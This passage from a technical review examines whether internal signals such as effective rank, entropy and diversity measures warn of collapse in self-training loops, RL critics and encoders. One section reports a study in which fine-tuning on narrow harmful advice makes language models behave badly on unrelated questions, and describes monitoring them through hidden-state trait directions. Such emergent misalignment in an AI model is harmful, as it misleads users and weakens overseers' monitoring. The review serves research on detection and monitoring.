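Wang's experiments contain the clearest case of rank rising as a model deteriorates. Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B for 1,000 steps on a public collection of instructions and answers, under four conditions with three random seeds each. The healthy runs used the whole collection and an ordinary learning rate. The other three conditions used only one type of question, a learning rate 15 times as high, or eight examples repeated throughout. At four texts per step, each of the eight examples would have appeared about 500 times.

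| Training condition | Held-out loss | Covariance effective rank | Centred RankMe, compared with healthy runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.53 | 175 | – |
| One type of question | 2.59 | 179 | higher by 4.2 s.d. |
| Learning rate 15 times as high | 3.15 | 183 | lower by 3.6 s.d. |
| Eight examples repeated | 4.43 | 329 | higher by 13.5 s.d. |

The last column shows the gap between conditions divided by the variation between seeds. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of that variation, so 13.5 standard deviations (s.d.) is not a precise measure of certainty. But the rank rose in all three runs with repeated examples.

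Those runs suffered by far the most damage. Their loss of 4.43 corresponds to a perplexity of about 84, compared with about 13 in the healthy runs. Yet their covariance effective rank was almost twice the healthy value, so a monitor that treats high rank as good would have picked the worst model as the best. Changing the alarm threshold would not fix this, because such a monitor looks for a fall in rank, and here the rank rose. With the high learning rate, centred RankMe fell, as conventionally expected. The covariance effective rank rose slightly, but within the variation between seeds. In a separate set of runs at the same high learning rate, uncentred RankMe rose in two of three seeds, while centred RankMe fell in all three.

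The usual interpretation looks even worse when the runs are compared with the model before fine-tuning. That model had a covariance effective rank of 192 on these rescaled last-layer states. Healthy training lowered it to 175, a larger fall than either training on one type of question or the excessive learning rate produced. An alarm based on falls from the starting checkpoint would therefore have gone off first, if at all, on the healthy runs. The fall during healthy training also conflicts with the steady rise that Li and colleagues saw during supervised fine-tuning. Differences in model size or measurement could contribute to this conflict, since Li and colleagues used a much larger model and measured only the final token of web texts, while Wang measured every token of texts like those used in training.

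The increase under repetition came from variance spreading into weaker directions. Variance along the strongest direction fell from 84.8 to 74.5, while total variance rose from 650 to 820. That direction's share therefore fell from 13 to 9 per cent, and variance outside it grew by about a third. These quantities had levelled off by step 200. Wang calls the pattern "dispersion" and does not claim to know why overfitting produces it.

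Mean cosine similarity was the only signal that moved in the same direction in all three altered conditions. It ended below its healthy value each time, meaning that the token vectors were less alike than in the healthy runs. In vision, by contrast, collapse usually makes representations more similar. But the pattern is consistent only when compared with healthy runs. On rescaled vectors, total variance determines mean cosine similarity, so the starting model's variance of 650 implies a similarity of about 0.37. Healthy training raised that to 0.394, while training on one type of question left it almost unchanged at 0.368. Without a parallel run on real text, like the control that Gupte and colleagues used, someone monitoring a self-training loop would have seen almost no change when the model trained on one type of question.

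Whether self-generated data can cause the same dispersion probably depends on how much the loop repeats itself. Suppose a model trains on text that it has just written, sampled from its own unaltered probabilities $p(x)$. Averaged over every text $x$ that it could write, the gradient that training follows is zero:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\nabla\ln p(x)=\sum_x\nabla p(x)=\nabla\sum_x p(x)=\nabla 1=0.$$

A large, fresh corpus therefore gives the model almost no consistent push at first, and only sampling errors move it. A small corpus has larger sampling errors, and repeated passes over it push the model in the same direction each time, as the eight repeated examples did.

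On this reasoning, a loop that keeps a few highly rated answers and trains on them for many epochs is the most likely to resemble Wang's worst case. Narrow subject matter alone seems less dangerous, because training on one type of question raised held-out loss by only 2.2 per cent. But Wang did not train on generated text, so the comparison is an inference. Filtering answers or sampling at a low temperature also shifts the training data in a consistent way, which could affect rank differently.

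In Wang's later alarm test, a two-sided monitor, which reacts to movement in either direction, detected the damage, but not consistently earlier than held-out loss did.

### Collapsed critics that keep learning

Reinforcement learning researchers were the first to treat low rank as a sign of a failing self-training loop. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues described value networks that lose effective rank as they train on their own predictions. Later work added dormant units, which produce almost no output on any input, as a second sign, and proposed resetting a network when too many of its units become dormant. But Gulcehre and colleagues had already found in 2022 that rank tracked performance poorly when agents learned from a fixed record of past behaviour, according to *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026).

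Bu and colleagues separated collapse from another possible failure, runaway growth in the network's value estimates. Their agents controlled simulated robots, and most of the 612 runs used Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm in which one network chooses actions and a value network, the critic, evaluates them. The researchers deliberately made the critics large, left out the usual normalisation, and updated them 2 to 16 times per simulation step. They counted a run as failed if it diverged, meaning that an automatic guard stopped it because the critic's loss exceeded $10^8$, its average value estimate exceeded $10^6$, or either stopped being a finite number.

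On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, critics lost most of their effective rank without diverging. At 16 updates per step, the median effective rank fell from 415 before learning began to 120 at the first measurement afterward. Much of the drop was therefore the loss of the random variety present in an untrained network, similar to the early drop in language-model pretraining. More than three quarters of the critic's units also became dormant. Even so, the agent's reward kept rising through 60,000 steps, and the guard stopped none of the runs.

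A collapsed critic can still learn, but less than it might have otherwise. Repeatedly resetting the critic produced a higher reward by 60,000 steps in all six paired comparisons. A run can also deteriorate badly without meeting this definition of failure. When Bu and colleagues extended four runs without resets to 200,000 steps, one ended with less than half its best reward, and the guard never stopped it. That run was also the only one of the four whose value estimates grew past 1,000.

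The strongest test of early warning used two robots, Walker2d and Ant, at four updates per step. Only the random seed differed between runs, but some diverged within 80,000 steps and others did not. Bu and colleagues measured each signal at 15,000 steps, well before the guard stopped any of these runs, and predicted each run's outcome using a model fitted to the other runs. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen run that diverged receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen run that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

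| Signal at 15,000 steps | Walker2d (31 of 64 runs diverged) | Ant (11 of 32 runs diverged) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in rank after learning starts | 0.792 | 0.935 |
| Early growth in value estimates | 0.780 | 0.978 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.381 | 0.372 |

Bu and colleagues attribute the worse-than-chance dormancy scores to the method of prediction, not to a signal that would work in reverse. With an uninformative signal, the fitted model can do little more than predict the failure rate among the other runs. On Walker2d, that rate is 30 out of 63 when the excluded run failed and 31 out of 63 when it survived. Failing runs therefore receive slightly lower risk scores, which pushes the AUC below 0.5 even though the signal contains no information.

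Rank predicted divergence here when the measurement excluded the initial drop. On Walker2d, its score was indistinguishable from that of value growth. But rank did not give an earlier warning. In 24 diverging runs that Bu and colleagues logged more closely, value estimates left their normal range a median of 6,310 steps before the guard stopped the run. Rank left its normal range in only 14 of those runs, typically 500 steps after the value estimates. Training already computes the value estimates, while measuring rank requires a probe set and a singular-value decomposition.

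Using these forecasts to decide which runs to abandon gave similar results. Abandoning Walker2d runs with fast value growth would have saved 444,000 simulation steps across the 64 runs, after accounting for the good runs abandoned by mistake. The rank rule would have saved 438,000, and the dormancy rule would have wasted 261,000. The gap between the first two rules was wider on Ant, where value growth would have saved 247,000 steps and rank 151,000.

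Value growth also predicted divergence less well on new data. Its AUC was 0.875 without the extra fitting step on the first group of Walker2d runs, which Bu and colleagues used to choose the measurement window, but 0.723 on the second. The forecasts also concern only divergence, not whether a run is useful. No Ant run in this test earned a positive reward, including those that did not diverge. With another algorithm, TD3, value growth predicted divergence no better than chance. Smaller Soft Actor-Critic networks did not diverge at all in a shorter test on Walker2d.

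A high rank can accompany a poor result in the same setting. Adding layer normalisation to the critic kept its rank high and its share of dormant units near zero. The guard stopped none of the 32 runs with normalisation, compared with 17 of 32 without it. But where neither version diverged, the median reward was 85 with normalisation and 252 without.

In other systems, rank does fall as performance collapses. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a single planning model on eight Atari games. It mastered simple games such as Pong, but its scores on harder ones such as Seaquest rose and then collapsed. As they collapsed, the number of dormant units increased sharply, effective rank fell and the hidden-state vectors grew rapidly in length. Pu and colleagues attribute the collapse to competition between games inside the shared network, and a design that routed inputs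 through specialised sub-networks avoided it. Because the signals changed together, the result does not show which of them, if any, gives advance warning. Some internal quantity grew without control in both this system and the diverging critics, which is a reason to record the size of vectors and predictions alongside rank.

### An encoder that declines while its signals improve

To test a label-free signal properly, researchers need to know what the network should have learned, and natural data rarely provide that. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) therefore used three known numbers to generate images that imitate the pattern a high-energy particle leaves in a detector. Two numbers set the pattern's shape, and the third sets the particle's energy. At every checkpoint, Kakati measured how much of each number a simple linear readout recovered from the encoder. "Readability"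 is the average share of variation in these numbers that the readout explains on new images, so 1 is perfect.

Kakati trained the encoder, a small vision network with 700,000 parameters, for 300 epochs with LeJEPA, a method that rewards the network for representing two versions of the same pattern alike. This is a form of self-training because the network's own outputs serve as the targets. To prevent collapse, a second part of the objective, SIGReg, pushes the outputs towards an even, bell-shaped spread. Both versions of each pattern had the same shape and energy, so the objective did not require the encoder to discard any of the three numbers.

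The encoder still discarded some of this information. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, readability rose, then fell abruptly and never fully recovered, ending at least 0.07 below its peak. Across a wider group of 28 runs in which readability declined, median readability peaked at 0.97 and finished at 0.77. An untrained encoder already reaches about 0.56 with the default images, so these runs lost roughly half of what training had added.

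In 55 of the 56 declines across all of Kakati's experiments, almost exactly the same combination of the three numbers could no longer be read, while other combinations stayed readable. More flexible readouts did not recover it. This does not prove that the information had vanished, because a readout that Kakati did not try might find it.

While model quality declined, the training loss kept falling and the effective rank kept rising. In all 13 declining runs that Kakati checked in detail, RankMe was higher at the end of training than at a checkpoint before the decline. This is partly because RankMe does not subtract the average feature vector, which was the strongest direction in the spectrum. As that vector's share shrank, the spectrum became more even, which raises RankMe. But the centred version also rose in 11 of the 13 runs.

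Effective rank can increase even as a network loses knowledge. Suppose three directions encode three facts, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.2. Their covariance effective rank is 2.55. If noise with a variance of 0.5 replaces the third fact, the rank rises to 2.87, even though the network now encodes only two facts. Kakati did not establish that this happened in the encoder, but the definition of effective rank allows it.

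Kakati tracked eleven label-free signals through the declines:

- training loss, SIGReg and the standard deviation of the features;
- four measures based on the spectrum: RankMe, the decay exponent αReQ, NE-Sum (the stable rank), and the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value;
- three based on how inputs relate to one another: Self-Cluster, which measures how much they bunch together, DSE, an entropy of the similarities between them, and TwoNN, the estimate of intrinsic dimension from nearest neighbours;
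- LiDAR, an effective rank of the differences between groups of inputs, after discounting variation within each group.

At every checkpoint after the decline began, the declining runs scored better than the runs that did not decline on eight of the eleven measures. They scored consistently worse only on αReQ, and results were mixed for the loss and the singular-value ratio. The comparison is somewhat imprecise because a run without a decline has no starting point to align with the others. Kakati tried several alignments, and most of the results held, though SIGReg's did not.

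Using the signals to choose the best checkpoint worked no better. In every declining run, the checkpoint with the lowest training loss and the one with the highest RankMe both came at or after the start of the decline. Choosing either one led to a median readability drop of 0.21, the same as keeping the final checkpoint. Selecting by αReQ tended to give early checkpoints, which avoided most of this drop but lost a little readability in runs that never declined.

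A signal might still be useful as an alarm if its behaviour changes suddenly, even in the "good" direction. Kakati tested this on 41 runs, 28 of which declined, using three standard change-detection methods. The thresholds came from separate control runs that had not declined. An alarm counted as timely if it came within ten epochs before or after the decline began. Two declines began too close to the end of the monitoring period to score, which left 26.

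| Signal, with its best method and variant | Timely alarms out of 26 declines |
|---|---|
| TwoNN | 9 |
| αReQ, without centring | 9 |
| SIGReg | 9 |
| RankMe | 6 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest singular value | 5 |
| NE-Sum, training loss, feature standard deviation | 4 each |
| LiDAR | 3 |
| DSE, Self-Cluster | 2 each |

These scores overstate how well the signals work, because Kakati picked the best combination for each one after seeing the results. Some alarms would also be timely by chance. Checkpoints were ten epochs apart, so the timely window contained three of the 28 monitored checkpoints in the longer series and three of the 13 in the shorter. One alarm at a random checkpoint in every run would therefore be timely in about three to six of the 26 declines, and RankMe's score is within that range.

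False alarms make the leading signals even less useful. Of the 13 runs that never declined, TwoNN raised an alarm in six or seven, αReQ in five and SIGReg in two. An alarm that counted as timely could still come after the decline had begun, because Kakati dates the onset from the point where a fifth of the eventual loss has already occurred.

The decline never occurred when the two versions of a pattern had slightly different shapes, or when the encoder learned by filling in hidden parts of an image instead. With SIGReg at its recommended strength, only three of ten runs declined, but in those three the loss still fell and RankMe still rose. These results come from one artificial image source, small encoders and a simplified training recipe, so they are weak evidence of how often such declines happen in practice. Kakati also tested only three detection methods, and a better one might extract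 more information from the same signals.

Kakati first computed LiDAR, by mistake, on groups of images that shared the same energy but had different shapes, instead of groups that shared both. Two of the detection methods then caught 23 to 25 of the 26 declines on time and raised at most one false alarm in the 13 healthy runs. The groups differed mainly in energy, so LiDAR's strongest direction tracked energy and weakened as the encoder lost information about it. That made the spectrum more even and raised the score, which made LiDAR useful for detecting the decline even though a higher score is supposed to indicate improvement. Building such groups required knowing which numbers generated each image and varying one while holding another fixed. This suggests that to build a better monitor for a real self-training loop, someone would have to choose in advance which distinctions to protect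 and design the probe set around them.

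## Whether internal changes come before visible failure in self-training loops

No published study appears to have tested for early warning directly by tracking the effective rank of hidden states alongside held-out loss through a self-training loop. The available evidence concerns related signals. In one set of small language models, prediction entropy fell before perplexity rose sharply, but this lead disappears under a stricter definition of failure. In another loop, generated text became less varied, but nobody measured a lead time. In ordinary fine-tuning, one group measured the lead or lag in each run and found a median lead of zero.

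### Falling entropy on TinyStories

The main timing result comes from Zhang, who trained a small language model on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and then on data containing a growing share of the model's own output. The planned synthetic share was 25% in generation 1, 50% in generation 2, 75% in generation 3 and 100% from generation 4 onwards. Zhang counted contraction as starting when entropy on the probe set fell below half its initial value, and visible failure as starting when perplexity rose above five times its minimum and stayed there.

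Zhang ran this loop with five random seeds, and all five runs failed, with final perplexity averaging about 190 million. Zhang reports that contraction came before visible failure in every run, by a median of two generations. Contraction began at a median of generation 4, and visible failure at a median of generation 6.

The published quartiles do not support a lead in every run. The lower and upper quartiles are generations 4 and 6 for contraction, and both are generation 6 for visible failure. With five runs, the upper quartile is normally the fourth-lowest value. At least two runs therefore contracted at generation 6 or later, but at most one failed after generation 6, so at least one run had no lead. The other common way of calculating quartiles gives the same result. Zhang's rule for dating contraction also favours an early date. When entropy alone was ambiguous, Zhang used the earlier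 of the dates given by the entropy and drift criteria, but did not give a threshold for drift.

The training schedule could also explain the timing. The median start of contraction was generation 4, the first generation scheduled to include no real text. An alarm triggered only by the switch to fully synthetic data, with no measurement of the model, would have had the same median lead of two generations. Runs that made this switch at different generations could show whether measuring entropy improves on that alarm.

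None of this tests effective rank, which Zhang leaves to future work.

### The same alarm on GPT-2

Zhang repeated the experiment on GPT-2 with Wikipedia text and published the readings for every generation. The table shows an open-loop run, which had no limit on the share of synthetic text, and a run that kept 10 per cent real text in the mix.

| Generation | Open loop: entropy | Open loop: perplexity | 10% real: entropy | 10% real: perplexity |
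|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 74.7 | 1.79 | 33.6 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 102.5 | 1.87 | 33.3 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 156.4 | 2.05 | 30.8 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 181.5 | 2.10 | 30.4 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

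In the earlier calculation, the entropy alarm in the open loop comes three generations before failure by Zhang's definition, but one generation after it if failure means a 5 per cent rise in perplexity.

Arguably, halving is a demanding threshold for entropy, and the entropy alarm should be as sensitive as the loss alarm. Both quantities are measured in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of information, so the alarms can use the same threshold. If each alarm fires after a change of one nat (a fall from the starting entropy, or a rise from the lowest loss), the entropy alarm fires at generation 3 and the loss alarm at generation 5. With a threshold of half a nat, they fire at generations 2 and 4, so the entropy alarm fires two generations earlier in both cases.

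Entropy also falls when training goes well, which makes it harder to use as a warning. It dropped by 0.84 nats over the first two generations of the open loop, while perplexity improved from 30.9 to 23.0. In a third run, where Zhang's controller limited the synthetic share, entropy had fallen by 1.02 nats at generation 10, but perplexity was still healthy at 21.0. The half-nat alarm would have fired in that run at generation 2 and the one-nat alarm at generation 10. A 1.2-nat alarm would distinguish that run from the open loop, but it would fire in the first generation of the run with 10 per cent real text.

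That run is a false alarm by Zhang's thresholds. Its entropy fell below half the starting value at generation 2, but its perplexity peaked at 34.0, only 22 per cent above the earlier low of 27.8. Perplexity then fell to 29.7, slightly better than its starting value, reversing most of the rise without any change to the training. If a 5 per cent rise counts as failure, the alarm and the failure happen at the same time.

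Zhang describes a hidden phase of collapse, when entropy is below half its starting value but perplexity is still about where it began. No recorded generation of the open loop fits that description. When its entropy first fell below half its starting value, its perplexity had already risen 62 per cent. The run with 10 per cent real text fits the description at generations 2 and 3, but it never collapsed.

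The GPT-2 figures give some support to Zhang's broader claim that one cannot judge a model's condition from perplexity at a single checkpoint. In the open loop, perplexity was nearly the same at generation 1 (25.7) and generation 3 (25.2), but entropy fell from 3.07 to 2.12. Perplexity then improved from generation 1 to generation 2, but doubled from generation 3 to generation 4. Logging perplexity at every checkpoint would still distinguish the two generations, because it was falling at generation 1 and rising at generation 3.

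### How sampling temperature can produce a lead

Part of the fall in entropy comes from how Zhang generated the text. Zhang sampled from the TinyStories model at a temperature of 0.7, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results to sum to 1. This makes likely tokens even likelier, so a model that perfectly matches the distribution of this text has lower entropy than the model that generated it.

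Suppose there are only three tokens, with true probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each generation learns a sharpened version of the previous generation's distribution, with no sampling or fitting error.

| Generation | Entropy | Perplexity on real text, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 2.78 |
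| 6 | 0.07 | 6.32 |

Entropy falls below half at generation 4, and perplexity passes five times its minimum at generation 6. The exact match with Zhang's medians is a coincidence, since Zhang's early generations included real text. The example has no hidden phase, because one steady process changes both columns from the first generation. The two-generation lead comes entirely from the choice of thresholds. If failure were defined as a 5 per cent rise in perplexity, the entropy alarm would come two generations late.

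Sharpening was much stronger in Zhang's image-classification test, where the network trained on its own labels at a temperature of 0.1. At that temperature, a prediction of 60 per cent for one class and 40 per cent for another becomes a target of about 98 and 2 per cent. Zhang reports that entropy fell before visible degradation in this test too, but does not say in which generation either change began. Training on such sharp targets would lower entropy early whether or not accuracy was about to decline.

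### Fifty generations of generated text

Gu and colleagues tested their log-determinant monitor, SIGMA, on OPT-125M, an open language model with 125 million parameters. In each generation, the model wrote a continuation for each of 1,000 passages of technical documentation and was then trained on only those continuations for five epochs. They ran two versions of this loop for 50 generations each, one that restarted from the original model every generation and one that continued from the previous generation's weights.

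At each checkpoint the model answered the same prompts, and SIGMA measured the variety of the answers, not of the hidden states. In the table, the sensitive measure is estimated by assuming that the unread texts resemble the sample, and the conservative measure comes from the worst-case bound.

| Change after 50 generations | Restarting from the original model | Carrying weights forward |
|---|---|---|
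| Sensitive measure | −151 | −1,537 |
| Conservative measure | −142 | −2 |

Dividing the change in the sensitive measure by 384, the number of embedding dimensions, gives the average change in log-variance per direction. Restarting lowered the geometric mean of the variances by about a third, and carrying weights forward lowered it by about 98 per cent. This is strong evidence that accumulated weight changes matter, although it comes from one run of each kind.

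The intermediate readings show less warning than the endpoints suggest. With restarts, the sensitive measure had already fallen by 139 at generation 5 and then varied between −108 and −181. With weights carried forward, it was within that range at generations 5 (−127) and 6 (−156). It reached −277 at generation 7, so an alarm set to stay silent on the restarted run could not have fired before then. Later readings also jumped, from −1,323 at generation 34 to −305 at generation 35 and back to −1,285 at generation 36.

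The conservative measure ended with a change of −2 but swung even more widely during the run. It rose to +1,921 at generation 19 and was above its starting value in 29 of the 50 generations. Such a rise is hard to explain by the geometry of the texts because, under the measure's formula, a gain that large with even one text unread would require about 57,000 observed texts, or roughly 300 answers to every prompt. More likely, the number of unread texts dropped to zero in some generations. Changes in the number of answers could also have disturbed the sensitive measure.

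In the restarted run, the two measures differed by 8.2 to 8.9 from generation 1 onwards. The formulas give a nearly constant gap when every text is read. Gu and colleagues treat the agreement as a result, but the two measures are probably the same measurement in different forms.

They also conclude that a gap between the measures often comes before visible repetition in the text, but their appendices contain no measured timing to support this. They compare the measures with two simple counts on the same answers. The first, distinct-2, is the share of two-word sequences that are unique. The second, a concentration index, rises when a few phrases make up much of the text. The evidence on order is a plot that scales each curve to its own minimum and maximum and gives no alarm thresholds, onset generations or lead times.

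That rescaling can make a signal look late. When weights were carried forward, the concentration index rose almost a thousandfold, from 0.0001 to 0.097. A tenfold rise early in the run would cover only about 1 per cent of the plot's height, so repetition could have been growing for many generations while its curve looked flat.

Correlations between the measures don't show which changed first either, because they compare readings from the same generation. In the restarted run, the sensitive measure had a correlation of 0.93 with distinct-2, so counting word pairs would have given much the same information without an encoder. With weights carried forward, that correlation was −0.17, but the measure's rank correlation with the concentration index was −0.69. Gu and colleagues deliberately left out perplexity, so their experiments can't show whether the text measure changed before held-out loss.

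Gu and colleagues generated text with a deterministic random seed for each passage. If those seeds were the same in every generation, replayed random draws could also account for some of the collapse. *Break Step* (2026) reports that recursive training loses word variety quickly when the sampler replays the same draws in every generation. All seven model checkpoints that lost variety under replay kept it when the draws were independent.

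### Leads reported in ordinary training

*Monitoring Neural Training with Topology* (Kalinowski, 2026) reports internal changes several epochs before visible failure, but its method can only produce a positive lead. Kalinowski links each embedding to its nearest neighbours and tracks the separate pieces, loops and hollow spaces in the resulting structure. A Collapse Index combines the loss of these features with measures of how unstable the structure is from one epoch to the next. The largest weight, 40 per cent, is on fragility, which measures how close the latest changes came to breaking existing loops.

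Kalinowski fine-tuned three sentence encoders to match human ratings of sentence similarity, and trained models of facts that change over time. Neither is a self-training loop. For each configuration, Kalinowski correlated the index with later task performance at several delays and reported the delay with the best correlation as the lead. Because only delays in which the index came first were considered, even an irrelevant signal would have a positive lead. The longest reported leads are six epochs. If the search covered delays of one to six epochs, picking one at random would give an average lead of 3.5 epochs.

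One encoder, sbert-base, had average leads of 4.4 to 5.6 epochs, and a rising index tended to precede worse performance in its middle and later layers. For bert-base, the average lead was about three epochs, but the correlation had the wrong sign in every layer (0.31 to 0.59), meaning that a rising index tended to precede better performance. In the sentence encoders, the index also moved about 1.4 epochs before IsoScore, a measure of how evenly variance spreads across directions. In the other models, the index moved first in only 30 per cent of experiments and at roughly the same time as IsoScore in another 40 per cent.

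The timing is much clearer in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026). Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The researchers fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Before training, they compared each model's hidden states under prompts that encouraged and discouraged traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and found seven directions associated with these traits. Every ten training steps, they measured how far the average hidden state on 115 neutral prompts had moved along those directions.

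A statistical model trained on labelled runs estimated the rate of misaligned answers from these seven movements, and the alarm fired when the estimate passed 6 per cent. On held-out datasets, the alarm missed 1.8 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0 per cent of safe ones. An alarm based on training loss missed 47 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. The hidden states therefore contained information about the damage that the training loss did not capture.

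The internal changes didn't give earlier warning than the behaviour itself. Of 24 dangerous runs, the alarm fired before the measured rate passed 6 per cent in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. The median lead was 0 steps and the mean was 0.4. Checkpoints were ten steps apart, so the mean amounts to a net gain of one checkpoint across all 24 runs. The average lead was about 3.3 steps on harmful financial advice, so on the other dangerous dataset the alarm was about 2.5 steps late on average.

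This result is less surprising given that Nghiem and colleagues trained the alarm to estimate the present rate of misaligned answers, not a future one. A model trained to predict the rate 50 steps ahead might detect earlier signs in the same hidden states, if there are any. Simply measuring how far the hidden states move would be a poor substitute, because harmless training on the same prompts moved them 72 per cent as far as harmful training did in Llama and 65 per cent as far in Qwen.

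### How early held-out loss responds

An internal signal can give little advance warning if held-out loss rises in the first generation. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, studied self-training in OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, far larger than the models used by Zhang or Gu and colleagues. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens and trained on them. When it wrote without a prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity on its original training corpus rose from 11.04 to 11.34 in round 1, then to 11.65 and 11.84. Its average score on six standard tests fell from 59.9 to 59.5, 58.9 and 58.6.

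The larger model's results were less consistent. In round 1, its perplexity fell from 9.61 to 9.32, which alone would have looked like an improvement, but its average test score also fell, from 65.3 to 64.5. Perplexity then rose to 9.96 and 10.24 in later rounds. A separate comparison of round 1 shows perplexity rising from 10.50 to 10.60, so the early fall may depend on which texts the researchers scored. The models had also already trained on the corpus, so this is not strictly held-out loss.

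Nakamura and colleagues also measured the variety of each generated corpus, as one minus the average cosine similarity between text embeddings. They found no consistent relationship between this measure and test scores. Their measure differs from the log-determinant, but the finding is a reason to be cautious about applying Gu and colleagues' result to larger models.

The repeatedly refitted Gaussian suggests why loss might respond quickly. In the earlier example, which has ten dimensions and 1,000 samples per generation and starts from the true distribution, the expected loss on real data rises by 0.0325 nats in the first generation, with a standard deviation of about 0.006 between runs. Scoring 1,000 real points with both the old and the new model would measure that rise to within about 0.008. The log-determinant of the covariance falls by 0.055 on average in the same generation, but with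 a standard deviation of 0.14. The expected fall grows roughly in proportion to the number of generations, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root, so the fall takes about 26 generations to reach twice the standard deviation.

The loss has this advantage because every random error in the fit raises it, while errors in the log-determinant can be positive or negative and partly cancel. This depends on the model starting from the true distribution, where any change makes it worse. A real model may still be learning from its training data, and that improvement can hide early damage, as it may have done in Zhang's first two GPT-2 generations. Comparing the loss with that of a control trained on real text would remove much of this effect.

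The loss must also be measured on real text. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026), a model's perplexity on its own generated corpus fell by 68 per cent, from 41.2 to 13.1, over eleven generations. Anyone monitoring that figure would have seen what looked like steady improvement. Over the same period, question marks in the text fell by 92 per cent and parenthetical phrases by 57 per cent, while discourse markers more than doubled. Counting these features would have revealed the change with almost no computation.

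### The comparison still missing

Gupte and colleagues came closest to a direct test by measuring both held-out perplexity and the error of a frozen sparse autoencoder on hidden states in Pythia-160M. The perplexity gap and the autoencoder's error both grew over the generations. Gupte and colleagues did not measure whether one crossed a threshold before the other, and their internal signal was not effective rank.

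Their analysis of a linear autoencoder shows how the two differ. Suppose the autoencoder can keep only one direction of a two-dimensional cloud of points with variances 4 and 1. It keeps the direction with variance 4, so its error is 1. If training then rotates the cloud by 90 degrees, the frozen autoencoder keeps the direction that now has variance 1, and its error rises to 4. An updated autoencoder would still have an error of 1, so the extra error of 3 comes entirely from the autoencoder being out of date. The rotation does not change the effective rank.

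Something similar seems to have happened in Pythia. When Gupte and colleagues retrained the autoencoder on each generation, most of the extra error disappeared. Simple classifiers that used all of the autoencoder's features also recovered their accuracy, but those limited to the few most useful features did not. The information was still there but spread over more features. The frozen autoencoder's error can therefore rise when representations are reorganised without losing rank.

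Some failures in self-play research could be used to test directly whether internal changes come first. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that the average maths score of a 4-billion-parameter model trained with R-Zero, an earlier self-play method, fell from 49.1 after iteration 3 to 42.9 at iteration 5. With saved checkpoints from such a run, researchers could measure hidden-state rank and held-out loss at every iteration and see which changed first. An alarm based on rank would have to react to a change in either direction, because effective rank rose in all 13 declining encoders that Kakati checked. Wang compared internal signals with held-out loss, but in ordinary fine-tuning.

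Measuring false alarms also requires self-training runs that stay healthy, and these can be hard to produce. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) describes an attempt with Pythia models, using a detector fixed in advance. All the runs trained only on generated text degraded, and so did all nine runs with 25 to 75 per cent real text. Six runs with 50 or 75 per cent real text stayed healthy when the learning rate was lower. A detector could have separated those six from the failures by responding to the milder training settings rather than to damage.

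## Setting alarm thresholds

An alarm threshold has to lie beyond the changes that occur in healthy runs. Such runs are usually scarce, and two are too few. When Wang calibrated an alarm on two healthy runs at a time, it detected every kind of damage, but it also sounded on every unseen healthy run. It sounded before held-out loss revealed the damage in only one of nine cases.

### From readings to deviations

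Building an alarm takes six steps: fixing the probe set, collecting healthy runs, standardising each signal, accumulating evidence over checkpoints, setting a threshold, and testing it on healthy runs not used to set it. The first step also includes fixing the layer, the rescaling and the formula for each signal, because changing any of them could shift a reading as much as damage would.

The healthy runs should have the same model, batch size, learning-rate schedule and length as the monitored run, and differ from one another only in random seed. If engineers change the training recipe, they need new healthy runs. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that, when monitoring models in use, the old calibration guarantees may no longer hold once a detector signals a change of regime.

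Standardising expresses each reading in units of normal variation. If $x_t$ is the reading at checkpoint $t$, and $m_t$ and $s_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the healthy runs at that checkpoint, the deviation is

$$z_t=\frac{x_t-m_t}{s_t}.$$

In Wang's healthy fine-tuning runs, the covariance effective rank ended at 174.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6. A reading of 171 would therefore be about 2.4 standard deviations below the mean.

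The signals need to be compared with those from healthy runs at the same checkpoint, because healthy training moves them too. Nghiem and colleagues built a version of their misalignment alarm that uses both the training step and how far the hidden states have moved, and calibrated it partly on a long run with harmless data. On a held-out set of risky financial advice, it flagged every dangerous checkpoint. On held-out harmless instructions, it raised no false alarms in three of the four models and flagged 2.8 per cent of checkpoints in the fourth.

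The standard deviation is harder to estimate than the mean. With normally distributed readings from only two runs, the estimate is less than half the true value 38 per cent of the time and less than a tenth of it 8 per cent of the time. When it is less than a tenth, an ordinary reading could appear to be ten or more standard deviations from the mean. *TrainSDC* (2026), which looks for hardware errors that silently corrupt training, addresses a similar problem by setting a minimum for its thresholds, so that an unusually quiet stretch cannot make the detector oversensitive. Its thresholds also adjust to recent readings. That works for sudden hardware errors but would be risky in a self-training loop, where the threshold could keep adjusting to a slow collapse and never trigger an alarm.

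### Three alarm rules

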